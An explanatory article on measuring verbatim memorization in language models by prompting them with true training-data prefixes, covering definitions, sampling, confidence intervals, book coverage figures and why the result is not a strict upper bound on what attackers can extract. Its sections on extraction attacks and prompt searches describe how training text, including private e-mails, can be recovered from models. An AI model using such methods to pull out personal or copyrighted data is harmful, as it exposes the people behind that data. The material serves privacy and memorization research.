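# Measuring worst-case memorization by prompting language models with their training data, and how it differs from practical extraction

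## What memorization and extraction mean, and what the test is

Large language models learn from very large collections of text, and they sometimes reproduce parts of that text word for word. This copying is a sign of memorization, which means that the model has stored a particular passage in some form, along with the general patterns of the language. The most common way to measure memorization is to give the model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the words that follow in the original. Researchers call this test discoverable extraction. Reports that introduce new models routinely include its result, according to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024).

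People measure memorization because a model may expose private information or reproduce copyrighted text from its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that memorization may also indicate overfitting, where a model has fitted its particular training examples instead of learning general patterns.

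The tester in this procedure has the training data, but someone who wants to recover a stranger's e-mail from a model usually does not have the first half of that e-mail. The test therefore doesn't measure how much such a person could recover, and comparing the two quantities requires some care because researchers use the relevant terms loosely.

### From a prompt to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, and Meta's Llama 1 models have 32,000 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, a model whose training data includes fairy tales will probably rate "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*).

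The model outputs only this list of probabilities. A separate procedure, called the decoding method, picks one token from the list. The program then appends that token to the prompt, runs the model again on the longer sequence, and repeats this until the text is long enough.

The simplest decoding method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling instead draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the vocabulary, while lowering it toward zero makes sampling approach greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

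Suppose that after "once upon a" the model gives "time" a probability of 0.90 and "midnight" 0.06, with the remaining 0.04 spread over other tokens. Greedy decoding produces "time" on every run. Top-k sampling with k = 2 produces "time" in about 94% of runs and "midnight" in the other 6%.

The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. For a prompt p and a continuation s made up of n tokens,

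Pr(s | p) = Pr(s₁ | p) × Pr(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × Pr(sₙ | p, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

The probability that a model generates a given continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the continuation gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a continuation in which every token has a probability of 90%. The whole continuation has a probability of about 0.5% at 50 tokens and 0.0027% at 100 tokens. So even a model that predicts each word well will rarely generate one exact wording of a long passage, unless nearly every token in it has an unusually high probability. When such a passage comes from the training data, they argue, its tokens almost always have such high probabilities because the model has memorized it.

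### Stored in the model, or present in its output

Training pushes a model toward memorization because it adjusts the weights (the numbers that determine what the model computes) to make the training text more probable. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) observe in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model that did this task perfectly would know which token follows every prefix in the training set. Real models fall far short of this and memorize only some passages, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand.

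Memorization here means the encoding of a specific passage in a model's weights. Carlini and colleagues wanted a definition that excludes more general knowledge, such as how to spell or facts that may come from many different pages. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-2 received the text "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", it continued with "94107", a correct zip code for the city. They did not want to count this as memorization, because the model could have learned the zip code from many pages.

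A memorized passage is in the model from the end of training onward, whether or not anyone ever prompts for it. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model by any means, with or without prompting. They call it regurgitation whenever the model generates such a copy, and extraction when a user set out to make it do so.

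A model can memorize a passage and still almost never produce it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this for *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose training data included the book. They divided the book into overlapping windows, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and computed the probability of the next 50. They did the same with a later book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. About 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in stretches to which the model assigned a higher probability than to anything original to the later book, and the researchers count this share as memorized. Only 12.3% lay in stretches that the model would produce within 100,000 attempts with 95% probability.

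A passage can count as memorized even when the model is extremely unlikely to generate it. Across the books tested, the minimum probability needed to count as memorized was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even at 10⁻²¹, a person sending a thousand queries per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of seeing the passage at least once.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compare what a model can reproduce, measured by prompting it with training text, with what it reproduces when the prompt is not designed to elicit training data. The models reproduced much less training text when prompted with everyday sentences than with true openings from the training data. With no prompt, however, they reproduced as much or more in three of the four pairings of model and training corpus, although most of this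 text was duplicated material such as licenses, code and templates.

### Which prompts count

A language model encodes features of its training text, so Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the argument that the information in a copied output sits in the prompt and the model is a neutral tool. The economist Tyler Cowen made that argument with a joke when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over outputs that closely matched its articles. If you measure a toothpick from exactly the right point and convert the length to binary and then to English, he said, you can read off the day's lead article, so perhaps the newspaper should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison because a toothpick, unlike a model, has not been trained on any text.

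A model can output a string it has not memorized if the prompt supplies that string. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues called a string extractable if any prefix made it the model's most likely continuation. They noted that many models will follow the instruction "Repeat the following sentence", which makes every string extractable under this definition, so they used only short prompts. Cooper and colleagues later tested repetition with 3,000 passages of likely training text and 3,000 passages from elsewhere. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an openly documented chat model, copied both kinds at the same rate, so its success with the training text was not evidence of memorization.

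When a prompt contains only the opening of a passage, the model has to supply the rest. If it supplies the right words, either it memorized them or they were easy to predict.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, built their definition on such prompts, and it has become the standard one. In their Definition 3.1, a string s is extractable with k tokens of context if there is some prefix p, k tokens long, that meets two conditions. The training data must contain p immediately followed by s, and the model must produce s when it receives p as its prompt and decodes greedily. In symbols, with D for the training data, f for the model under greedy decoding, and p‖s for p followed by s:

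there is a p with |p| = k such that p‖s occurs in D and f(p) = s.

Their example is a training set that contains the line "My phone number is 555-6789". If the tester prompts the model with "My phone number is" and the most likely output is "555-6789", then the number is extractable with four words of context. A real test counts tokens instead of words. The definition does not depend on whether another prompt would also produce the number.

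Under a strict reading, a string meets the definition if any one of its prefixes in the training data makes the model produce it. A sentence that occurs in a hundred documents may have a hundred different prefixes. In practice, testers draw passages from the training data and try each one only with the prefix from that document, so they can miss strings that meet the definition through a prefix in another document.

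A failed test is also weak evidence that the model has not memorized the passage. Cooper and colleagues describe a Llama 1 model with 13 billion weights that was prompted with a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding gave slightly different wording from Fitzgerald's, so the test failed. But with top-k sampling (k = 40), the same model produces the exact words about one time in seven.

Papers also call discoverable extraction "discoverable memorization" or "greedy extraction", and the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) uses "k-extractable". The meaning of k also varies. It is the length of the prefix in Definition 3.1, the length of the suffix in the version by Hayes and colleagues, and the number of candidate tokens in top-k sampling. Hayes and colleagues also leave the decoding method open, so testers can use greedy decoding but don't have to.

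The test suits base models, which continue the text they receive. A chat assistant given a fragment of a novel tends to reply to it instead of continuing it.

### Why testers began to use the training data

Researchers developed the test because they were dissatisfied with real attacks as a way to measure memorization. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 memorized examples from a 40-gigabyte training set, which the researchers considered a loose lower bound. OpenAI had not released the training data, so they had to search the web by hand for each candidate output and could not do this for millions of outputs. Prompting with training text avoids this problem because the passage that supplies the prompt also supplies the correct answer, which a program can compare with the model's output. Using this method, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that GPT-J, an open model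 with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. They acknowledged that the method measures the worst case, "something that a practical attack cannot necessarily do".

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a training example x extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt p that makes the model produce x. They write this output condition as Gen(p) = x, where Gen is the model together with its decoding method. They call x discoverably memorized if the same condition holds when p is the true prefix of x.

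The restriction applies only to the prompts, so researchers can still use the training data to check the outputs. When Nasr and colleagues attacked open models, they wrote their prompts without using the training data, then searched that data to see which outputs were copies. This gives an accurate count of what an attacker obtained, but it does not mean that the attacker could have told which outputs were copies.

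"Extractable" thus has nearly opposite meanings, since Definition 3.1 requires the tester to have the training data and the definition of Nasr and colleagues requires that the adversary not have it. The later definition is also very broad, because it sets no limit on the number of attempts and, as Cooper and colleagues observe, still allows "repeat after me" prompts. The 2026 proposal by Cooper and colleagues keeps the phrase "extractable memorization" but requires evidence that the model memorized the passage, based on a comparison with text outside the training data. It also requires a high probability that the model produces the passage within a stated number of queries. The proposal allows true prefixes as prompts, so a passage can meet both requirements even if someone who doesn't know how it begins could not extract it.

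The test with true prefixes can miss sequences that an attacker can obtain. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a comparison on the 6-billion-weight GPT-Neo model. The model produced many sequences in response to both kinds of prompt, but it produced some only in response to their true prefix and others only in response to the attacker's prompts.

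## Running the test: sampling, splitting, generating and counting

Anyone who has a base model and its training data can run the test in six steps.

1. Get the training data, or a part of it that the developer has confirmed using.
2. Draw passages of 100 tokens from it at random.
3. Split each passage into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
4. Prompt the model with each prefix and have it generate 50 tokens.
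5. Compare the output with the true suffix, and count a match only if all 50 tokens agree.
6. Divide the number of matches by the number of passages, and report this rate with a confidence interval.

The two lengths are conventions. In the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models, 50 tokens are about 127 characters or 25 words, which Carlini and colleagues describe as well over the length of a typical English sentence. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues call 100 tokens in total an accepted minimum for treating a match as a sign of memorization, but describe the 50-token prefix as somewhat arbitrary. The developers of Pythia, another family of open models, used 32 tokens for each part.

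Suppose a tester draws 10,000 passages and the model completes 130 of them correctly. The extraction rate is 130/10,000, or 1.3%. Another 10,000 passages would have given a slightly different count, so the rate for the whole corpus is probably not exactly 1.3%. With r for the measured rate and n for the number of passages, the usual 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The margin of error here is 0.22 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.1% to 1.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many passages.

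The formula works poorly when there are few matches, so some testers instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. Cooper and colleagues did so in 2026 for OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They drew 5,000 passages uniformly from Wikipedia entries that the model had trained on. Greedy decoding reproduced the 50-token suffix for 37 passages (0.74%), which gives an interval of about 0.5% to 1.0%.

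Both methods assume that the results are independent, which isn't true when a tester generates several outputs from the same prompt. In one experiment by Barmina and colleagues, who generated ten outputs per prompt, the model copied training text in 2.15% of 9,988 outputs. A prompt that led to any copying did so in about seven of its ten outputs. The formula above would give an interval of 1.9% to 2.4%. They instead used a bootstrap, which recomputes the rate on many random resamples of the results, and got a wider interval of 1.35% to 3.01%.

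Testers can now use existing software for most of this work. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, present an open-source library from Meta that runs the test and reports the rates. They demonstrate it on Pythia 12B with 10,000 messages from the Enron e-mails, a public collection in the model's training data. They kept only messages with at least 100 tokens and split the first 100 tokens of each into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. Greedy decoding produced the exact suffix for 4.5% of the messages. They caution that such results depend on how the tester cleans and filters the text, and that their choices may not match those of Hayes and colleagues, who had run the test on the same collection.

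### Choosing the sample

The 4.5% measures memorization only for the openings of longer Enron e-mails, not for their later parts or for the web pages and code in the same training data. A tester who wants a rate for a whole corpus has to sample from all of it.

Testing a model on all of its training data usually takes too long. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues worked with the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They calculated that their largest model, with 6 billion weights, would need more than 30 years on a single graphics processor to complete every passage. A sample of 50,000 passages took a few hours.

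One of the samples in "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" was uniform, meaning every sequence in the corpus had the same chance of selection. The share of matches in a uniform sample estimates the share in the corpus, and the paper used this method to estimate that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile. (The paper gives the sample size as 50,000 sequences in its description of the method and 100,000 in its results.) But a uniform sample contains very few of the passages that occur hundreds of times in the data. A sample of 50,000 sequences is at most 0.02% of the Pile, which is too small to show how memorization changes with heavy duplication.

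They therefore built another sample, balanced by length and by number of duplicates. For each length, in steps of 50 tokens up to 500, they grouped sequences by how often they occur in the Pile and drew 1,000 from each group. One group, for example, held sequences that occur 6 to 8 times, and another 724 to 861 times. This gave about 50,000 sequences for each length and 500,000 in all. They used the last 50 tokens of each sequence as the suffix and the rest as the prefix.

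Counting the duplicates is the difficult part, because searching 800 gigabytes separately for each sequence would take far too long. Carlini and colleagues used a suffix array, which lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical sequences are next to each other in this list, so a program can go through it once and find every sequence that occurs a given number of times.

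The balanced sample shows how the rate changes from group to group, but its overall rate does not estimate the rate for the whole corpus. If 90% of a corpus's passages occur once and the model completes 0.5% of those, while the other 10% occur many times and the model completes 30% of them, the rate for the corpus is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.45%. A sample with equal numbers from both groups would give 15.25%. A tester who knows each group's share of the corpus can correct for this by weighting the groups by those shares, as in the first calculation. Carlini and colleagues did not report such a correction and told readers to look at the trend in the balanced sample rather than its absolute level.

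A random sample can also give some passages more weight than others. To estimate an average rate for Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent, Cooper and colleagues first drew 4,000 books and then took 10 passages from each. A passage in a short book was therefore more likely to be selected than one in a long book. Passages from the same book also tend to succeed or fail together, so the simple formula for the confidence interval would make the result look too precise. The researchers repeated the draw three times, with 40,000 passages each, to see how much the rate varied.

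Uniform sampling remains common. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) drew 50,000 passages uniformly from the Pile's general web pages. They did not preselect memorized text because they did not want their results to come only from the passages that are easiest to extract.

### Model size and duplication

Carlini and colleagues used their samples to study what makes memorization more common. They tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights (the largest model is also called GPT-J). On the balanced sample, the share of matches rose by about 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

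Rates on the uniform sample were much lower, but they also rose with model size. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, the largest model completed the last 50 in 7% of cases and the smallest in 4%. A test with 50-token prefixes would give lower rates, because shorter prefixes lead to fewer matches. Some of the matches were just predictable text, since a GPT-2 model that OpenAI had trained on other data completed 2% of the passages.

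A larger model does not memorize everything that a smaller one does. The 6-billion-weight model completed 14,792 passages and the 125-million-weight model completed 4,812, but the larger model failed on 293 of those 4,812. One passage that only the smallest model completed was a conference announcement that misspelled "United Kingdom" as "United Kingdo". The smallest model reproduced the error, but the largest model wrote "Kingdom", so its output did not match.

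The relation between size and memorization also holds best within one family of models. Meta trained its OPT models on deduplicated data that overlapped with the Pile. The OPT model with 66 billion weights completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation had prevented memorization or whether the two training sets differed too much. Later results for Books3 also differ between models of similar size. Cooper and colleagues found the highest average rate for Llama 3.1 70B, followed by Llama 2 70B and then Llama 1 65B.

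In the 2022 experiments, the GPT-Neo models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, and the completion rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of occurrences. The model with 2.7 billion weights completed 53.6% of passages that occurred 100 times when given 150 tokens of context. Some passages that occurred thousands of times still failed the test, but in many of these cases the model's output differed from the original only in unimportant characters.

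Removing duplicates before training reduces memorization but does not eliminate it. Carlini and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion weights from an earlier study, one trained on web text and the other on the same text with repeated 50-token strings removed. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original text, the model trained on the original completed 3.6% and the model trained without the repeated strings completed 1.2%. The benefit disappeared for passages that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because no practical method finds every near-copy in hundreds of gigabytes of text.

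A passage's success rate depends on its content as well as how often it occurs. In tests of T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, passages that occurred 138 to 158 times had a higher success rate than passages that occurred 159 to 196 times. Many passages in the less frequent group were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. Testers who compare groups by duplication should therefore read some passages from each group.

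*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) supports the general pattern. It compares ordinary training with training in which a model also learns to fill a gap from the text on both sides. The ordinary model needed several repetitions to memorize a passage, and each further repetition added less, in line with the logarithmic trend reported in 2022. The gap-filling model's memorization rate stayed low for small numbers of repetitions and then rose more steadily. The rate also depended on where the tested text appeared in the document.

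### Measuring a single document

A random sample from a corpus contains at most a few passages from any one book, too few to measure how much of that book a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues therefore used a sliding window to test passages along the whole length of a book. Their program takes 800 characters from the start of the file, converts them to tokens, and splits the first 100 tokens into a prefix and a suffix of 50 each. It then moves the starting point 10 characters forward and repeats the process until it reaches the end of the file. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 passages.

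The passages overlap heavily because the researchers did not know how the developers had cut the books into sequences for training. A model may fail on a passage that starts in one place and succeed on one that starts a few words later. The researchers also tried steps of 1, 50 and 100 characters, and found that a step of 10 missed only a little of what a step of 1 found, with a tenth of the computation. The full study of 200 books and 14 models still took 394 days of processor time.

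For each passage they computed the suffix probability, and they counted the suffix as extracted if this was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts on average. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie inside at least one extracted suffix. With τ for the probability threshold, L for the length of the book in characters, and span(z) for the characters that the suffix of passage z occupies,

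coverage(τ) = |⋃ span(z)| / L, where the union includes every z with p_z ≥ τ.

The union ensures that each character counts only once. Suppose a document has 1,000 characters and the model produces two suffixes, one at characters 301 to 500 and the other at characters 311 to 510. Together they cover 210 characters, so coverage is 21%.

A 50-token suffix is usually 150 to 200 characters long, so with steps of 10 characters, each part of the book lies inside 15 to 20 different suffixes. Only one of them has to succeed for that part to be covered, so coverage can be much higher than the share of passages that succeed. High coverage also does not mean that the model would write out the covered text in one piece, because every suffix in the calculation followed a true prefix from the book.

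The procedure tests the whole document, so coverage has no sampling error, but it depends on the step, the prefix and suffix lengths, and the threshold. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage is 96.3% at a threshold of 0.1%, 75.4% at 10% and 43.3% at 50%. Later work by Cooper and colleagues on near-verbatim matches uses the same method with a step of 20 characters.

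Other researchers use "coverage" for a different quantity. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes book memorization coverage, or bmc@k. The researchers who introduced this measure fine-tuned commercial models such as GPT-4o on an author's books, then prompted them 100 times for every excerpt of another book. They combined the extracted spans from all the generations and counted a word of that book as covered if at least one span contained it, so more generations can raise the figure but never lower it. The figure is not comparable with the share of a book that an unmodified model produces above a fixed probability.

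### Average rates and individual works

Average rates for books are low. Cooper and colleagues tested 13 models on random Books3 passages, and the highest average was about 0.6%, for Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the same model has memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of the book's Books3 file is 81.2%, but the file includes an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model has not memorized.

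These results are compatible because the average includes a very large number of books that the model has barely memorized. If all the books were the same length, and a model had memorized one in 200 completely and nothing from the others, a random sample of passages would give a rate of about 0.5%. The rate would be about the same if the model had memorized 0.5% of every book.

The table gives the coverage that Cooper and colleagues measured for five books at a threshold of 0.1%.

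| Book | Pythia 12B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.41% | 12.00% | 34.83% | 96.27% |
| *1984* | 1.88% | 12.50% | 67.27% | 81.19% |
| *Frankenstein* | 0.64% | 28.78% | 65.15% | 83.52% |
| *Beloved* | 0.09% | 0.34% | 1.87% | 12.54% |
| *A Little Life* | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.46% |

Most of the 200 books, like *A Little Life*, have coverage below 2% even for Llama 3.1 70B. The highly memorized ones are often popular. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, also found that extraction rates rose with a book's popularity in the Llama 3 70B family. Duplication is a likely explanation, since people quote and repost popular books more often. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their study had memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both containing famous quotations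 that appear all over the internet.

The distinction matters in copyright cases, where a court generally asks whether someone copied a particular work. Defendants have cited low average rates to describe memorization as a rare bug. A low average is good evidence that a model has not memorized most of its training data, but weak evidence about whether it has memorized a particular plaintiff's book.

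Coverage of a few books also cannot be treated as an average. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 of their 200 books at random and chose the other 100, which included bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta. Like the balanced sample from the Pile, this selection shows how much memorization varies, but the share of highly memorized books in it is not an estimate of the share in Books3.

### Where a run can go wrong

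Some errors in the test still produce a believable memorization rate, so the tester may not notice them. Tokenization, the conversion of text to tokens, is a common source. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. If a tester cuts the text after "once upon a " and leaves the final space in the prompt, the model receives the space as a separate token and must continue with "time", although in training it almost always saw " time" as a single token. The model may then fail to reproduce a passage it has memorized.

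*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that, with most widely used tokenizers, converting a prompt and its continuation to tokens separately is not guaranteed to give the same result as converting them together. The evaluation library lm-eval avoids most of the problem by moving any space at the end of a prompt to the start of the expected answer. A simpler solution for the memorization test is to convert the whole passage first and then split the list of tokens. When Cooper and colleagues sampled Books3, they also started each passage at a space so that it would not begin in the middle of a word.

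Many models also expect a special token at the start of every text, and some tokenizers do not add it automatically. Cooper and colleagues noticed this when they checked their program by repeating an experiment by Hayes and colleagues on 10,000 Enron passages. They reproduced the published results exactly, but found that the original program had left out the starting token. Adding it lowered Pythia 1B's greedy extraction rate from 0.76% to 0.74% and raised the share of passages with any chance of extraction under top-k sampling from 5.27% to 5.52%. The effect was small in this case, but a tester can avoid the mistake by checking the first token of a few prompts.

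The problem is more serious when the developer has not disclosed the training data. If the model fails to complete a passage, the tester cannot tell whether the model did not memorize it or never saw it. The extraction rate then has no clear meaning, because its denominator may include an unknown number of passages the model never saw. A match can still show that the model memorized a passage if the text is long and distinctive enough, but it does not show where the passage came from. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, for example, but the model completed a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These turned out to be quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

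Chat models are harder to test because the software around them places each message in a template with markers that show who is speaking. The template adds a marker for the start of the assistant's reply after the prefix, so the suffix is no longer the direct continuation of the model's input.

Satvaty and colleagues tested chat models by computing the probability of the true suffix directly, rather than relying on the model's reply. When they placed an unrelated or loosely related document before the prefix, some passages fell below their threshold for extraction and a smaller number rose above it. Most of these passages had been close to the threshold. Adding an instruction such as "continue this text" may therefore produce different matches from sending the prefix alone, so testers should report the exact prompt along with the rate.

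## In what sense the result is an upper bound

Researchers often treat the extraction rate as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover. Nasr and colleagues, for example, say that earlier work using this test measured an upper bound on the strength of an extraction attack.

1. The tester prompts the model with the exact words that precede the passage in the training data.
2. The tester also has the true suffix, so a program can recognize every success.
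3. An attacker without the training data has to guess what to type and has no answer key.
4. An attacker therefore recovers no more training text than the tester does.

The first three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because the tester makes little use of this knowledge. The standard test uses only one prompt per passage, whereas a real attacker may try thousands.

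### What the argument assumes

For the conclusion to follow, four more things have to be true:

- The true prefix is the best prompt available, so no other prompt succeeds where it fails.
- The attacker's decoding method is no stronger than greedy decoding.
- The attacker makes only one attempt at each passage.
- Only an exact copy of the true suffix counts as a recovery.

The upper bound is a working assumption, not a theorem, because nothing guarantees the conditions it depends on. For example, greedy decoding missed a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that a Llama 1 model reproduces about one time in seven when it samples. An attacker who sampled ten times would have about a 79% chance of seeing it at least once.

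The matching rule also excludes leaked text that would be useful to an attacker, such as a copy of a private letter with one wrong comma, or a passage from a different training document that begins the same way. Carlini and colleagues measured the second case in a separate experiment by searching the whole training set for each prompt together with the model's output. For passages that occurred 100 times, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% continued the prompt as some document in the training data does. They didn't use this search in their main experiments because it takes so much computation.

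A tester could try to turn the assumption about prompts into a guarantee by testing more of them. Cooper and colleagues provide a useful way to describe this. They call the set of prompts that a tester tries for a passage s its prompt class, P(s), and one way to score the passage is by the most successful prompt in the class. Let A(s) be the set of prompts that an attacker might type. If the decoding method and matching rule are the same for both, then

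if A(s) ⊆ P(s), the best score over A(s) ≤ the best score over P(s).

This inequality always holds, but it doesn't apply to the standard test, because P(s) there contains only the true prefix and attackers almost always use other prompts. The tester could enlarge P(s) to cover anything an attacker might type, but it would then include "repeat after me" prompts. The bound would still hold, but these prompts would push it toward 100% and make it useless.

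The claim also differs for individual passages and for totals. For individual passages, it is false if an attack recovers even one passage that the test misses, and Nasr and colleagues found 618 such passages for GPT-Neo 6B, although the test found more passages overall. An upper bound on the total can still hold despite these exceptions, but only as an observation about particular models and attacks.

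### Prompts that work better than the true prefix

The assumption that the true prefix is the best prompt can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose the line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", usually credited to the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, occurs in a thousand training documents. In most of them it follows some version of "as Wayne Gretzky said", but in one it follows a description of a poster in a dentist's waiting room. If the tester samples that document and prompts the model with its prefix, the model may continue with dental advice, and the test misses the memorized quotation. Someone who has never seen the training data could type "As Wayne Gretzky said" and get the quotation.

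The tester could fix the problem by trying every prefix that precedes the quotation anywhere in the data, as a strict reading of Definition 3.1 requires, but that would still leave out prompts that don't occur in the data.

Several groups have looked for such prompts, each starting from the true prefix or from the passage itself. Their results are therefore evidence about whether the true prefix is the best prompt, but much weaker evidence about what an outsider could find.

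The simplest change is to put another document in front of the prefix, as Satvaty and colleagues did with their 50,000 passages. They counted a 32-token suffix as extractable if its probability was above about one in 9 million. With 32-token prefixes and Llama 3 8B Instruct, 116 suffixes met this threshold with the prefix alone and 95 with a related document in front of it. The overlap they report between the two sets implies that 28 suffixes dropped out and 7 new ones qualified. But with 128-token prefixes, 24 dropped out and 37 new ones qualified, so the prefix alone gave the lower count.

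Putting other text before a prefix can greatly raise the probability of its continuation. When one prefix, the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", was used alone, the model gave the next 32 tokens a probability of about one in 1.7 billion. When the prompt began with a document that included a question about what to call a person who loves silence, the probability rose to about one in 6,700.

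More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, studied what someone could recover by combining many prompts and several versions of a model. They drew 100,000 sequences from the training data of Pythia and used 50 tokens from the middle of each as the suffix. They then varied the length and wording of the prompt, the size of the model and the point in training at which they tested it. A suffix x with prefix p counts as recovered under their definition, composite discoverable memorization, if

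there is a model Genᵢ and a prompt change Fⱼ such that Genᵢ(Fⱼ(p)) = x.

Varying the prompt recovered over 20% more training data, and using several versions of the model recovered up to 1.5 times as much as using one. Combining all the variations raised the extraction rate by up to a factor of two. Some suffixes appeared in response to a short prefix but not a longer one, and the combined results for all prefix lengths recovered more than even a 500-token prefix alone.

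This kind of count can only rise as the tester adds prompts, so part of the increase comes from making more attempts. More and colleagues also found that randomly removing or masking tokens in the prefix greatly lowered the rate. The true prefix therefore seems to work better than most altered versions, though some altered version often works on a passage where the original fails.

### Searching for prompts

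In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues dispute the idea that prompting with training text gives an upper bound. They used one language model to search for instructions that would make another model reproduce a given passage. They mainly tested Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, versions of Llama trained to follow instructions. The passages were 200, 300 or 500 tokens long and came from five kinds of text, including code, books and web pages. For comparison, they prompted the models with the first third of each passage.

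ROUGE-L scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, based on the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. By this measure, outputs from the searched prompts overlapped with the training text 23.7% more than outputs from true prefixes did.

The gain from searching for prompts varies a lot, and some of it reflects how poorly these instruction-trained models respond to a bare prefix. On C4, a collection of web text, Alpaca scored 0.143 with true prefixes and 0.203 with searched prompts. But the original Llama, a base model, scored 0.204 with true prefixes, so the search only recovered what instruction training had hidden. On code, Tulu scored 0.274 with true prefixes and 0.359 with searched prompts, which is also higher than the original Llama's 0.291 with true prefixes.

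Even a score of 0.359 is far from a word-for-word copy. The search also had access to the whole passage. It penalized prompts that shared wording with the suffix, but a prompt can describe a passage without quoting it, and a good description will raise the overlap whether or not the model memorized the passage. When Kassem and colleagues restricted the search to the prefix, the scores stayed about the same for most kinds of text but fell for code and books.

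Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, required exact copies. In their multi-prefix framework, a sequence s is memorized if a search finds enough different prompts that each make the model produce it. The required number is

P = ⌈η × |s|⌉,

where |s| is the length of the sequence and η is a score for how confidently and accurately the model continues the sequence from its own opening words. A long sequence that the model recalls well therefore needs more prompts than a short one that it recalls poorly. If η is zero, the sequence doesn't count as memorized.

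They applied both this criterion and the usual test to 95 famous quotations from the Pile, using five Pythia models.

| Pythia model | Quotations completed from their true opening | Quotations meeting the multi-prefix criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 67% | 20% |
| 410M | 76% | 40% |
| 1.4B | 73% | 71% |
| 6.9B | 55% | 84% |
| 12B | 46% | 83% |

For the 12B model, the true prefix was not the best prompt for at least 35 of the 95 quotations. The model failed to complete these quotations from the true prefix, but they still met the multi-prefix criterion.

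The figures for the smallest models are harder to interpret because the multi-prefix criterion is stricter than the usual test. It often requires several prompts to each produce the whole quotation, while the usual test requires only one prompt to produce the rest of the quotation. The 20% for the 160M model therefore doesn't mean that other prompts failed for the remaining 80%.

A search that is given the target text and can use the model's weights might be able to make the model output almost any text, so Dang and Mohaisen also ran the search on sequences the model shouldn't have memorized. The search found no prompts for 1,000 strings of random tokens. They then changed up to two words in each quotation, and the 6.9B model met the criterion for only 3 of the 95 altered versions.

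Both controls are probably harder for the search than an ordinary sentence the model has never seen. Random tokens don't form fluent text, and an altered quotation has to compete with the famous original. For 94 of the 95 altered quotations, the search found a prompt that produced the original instead.

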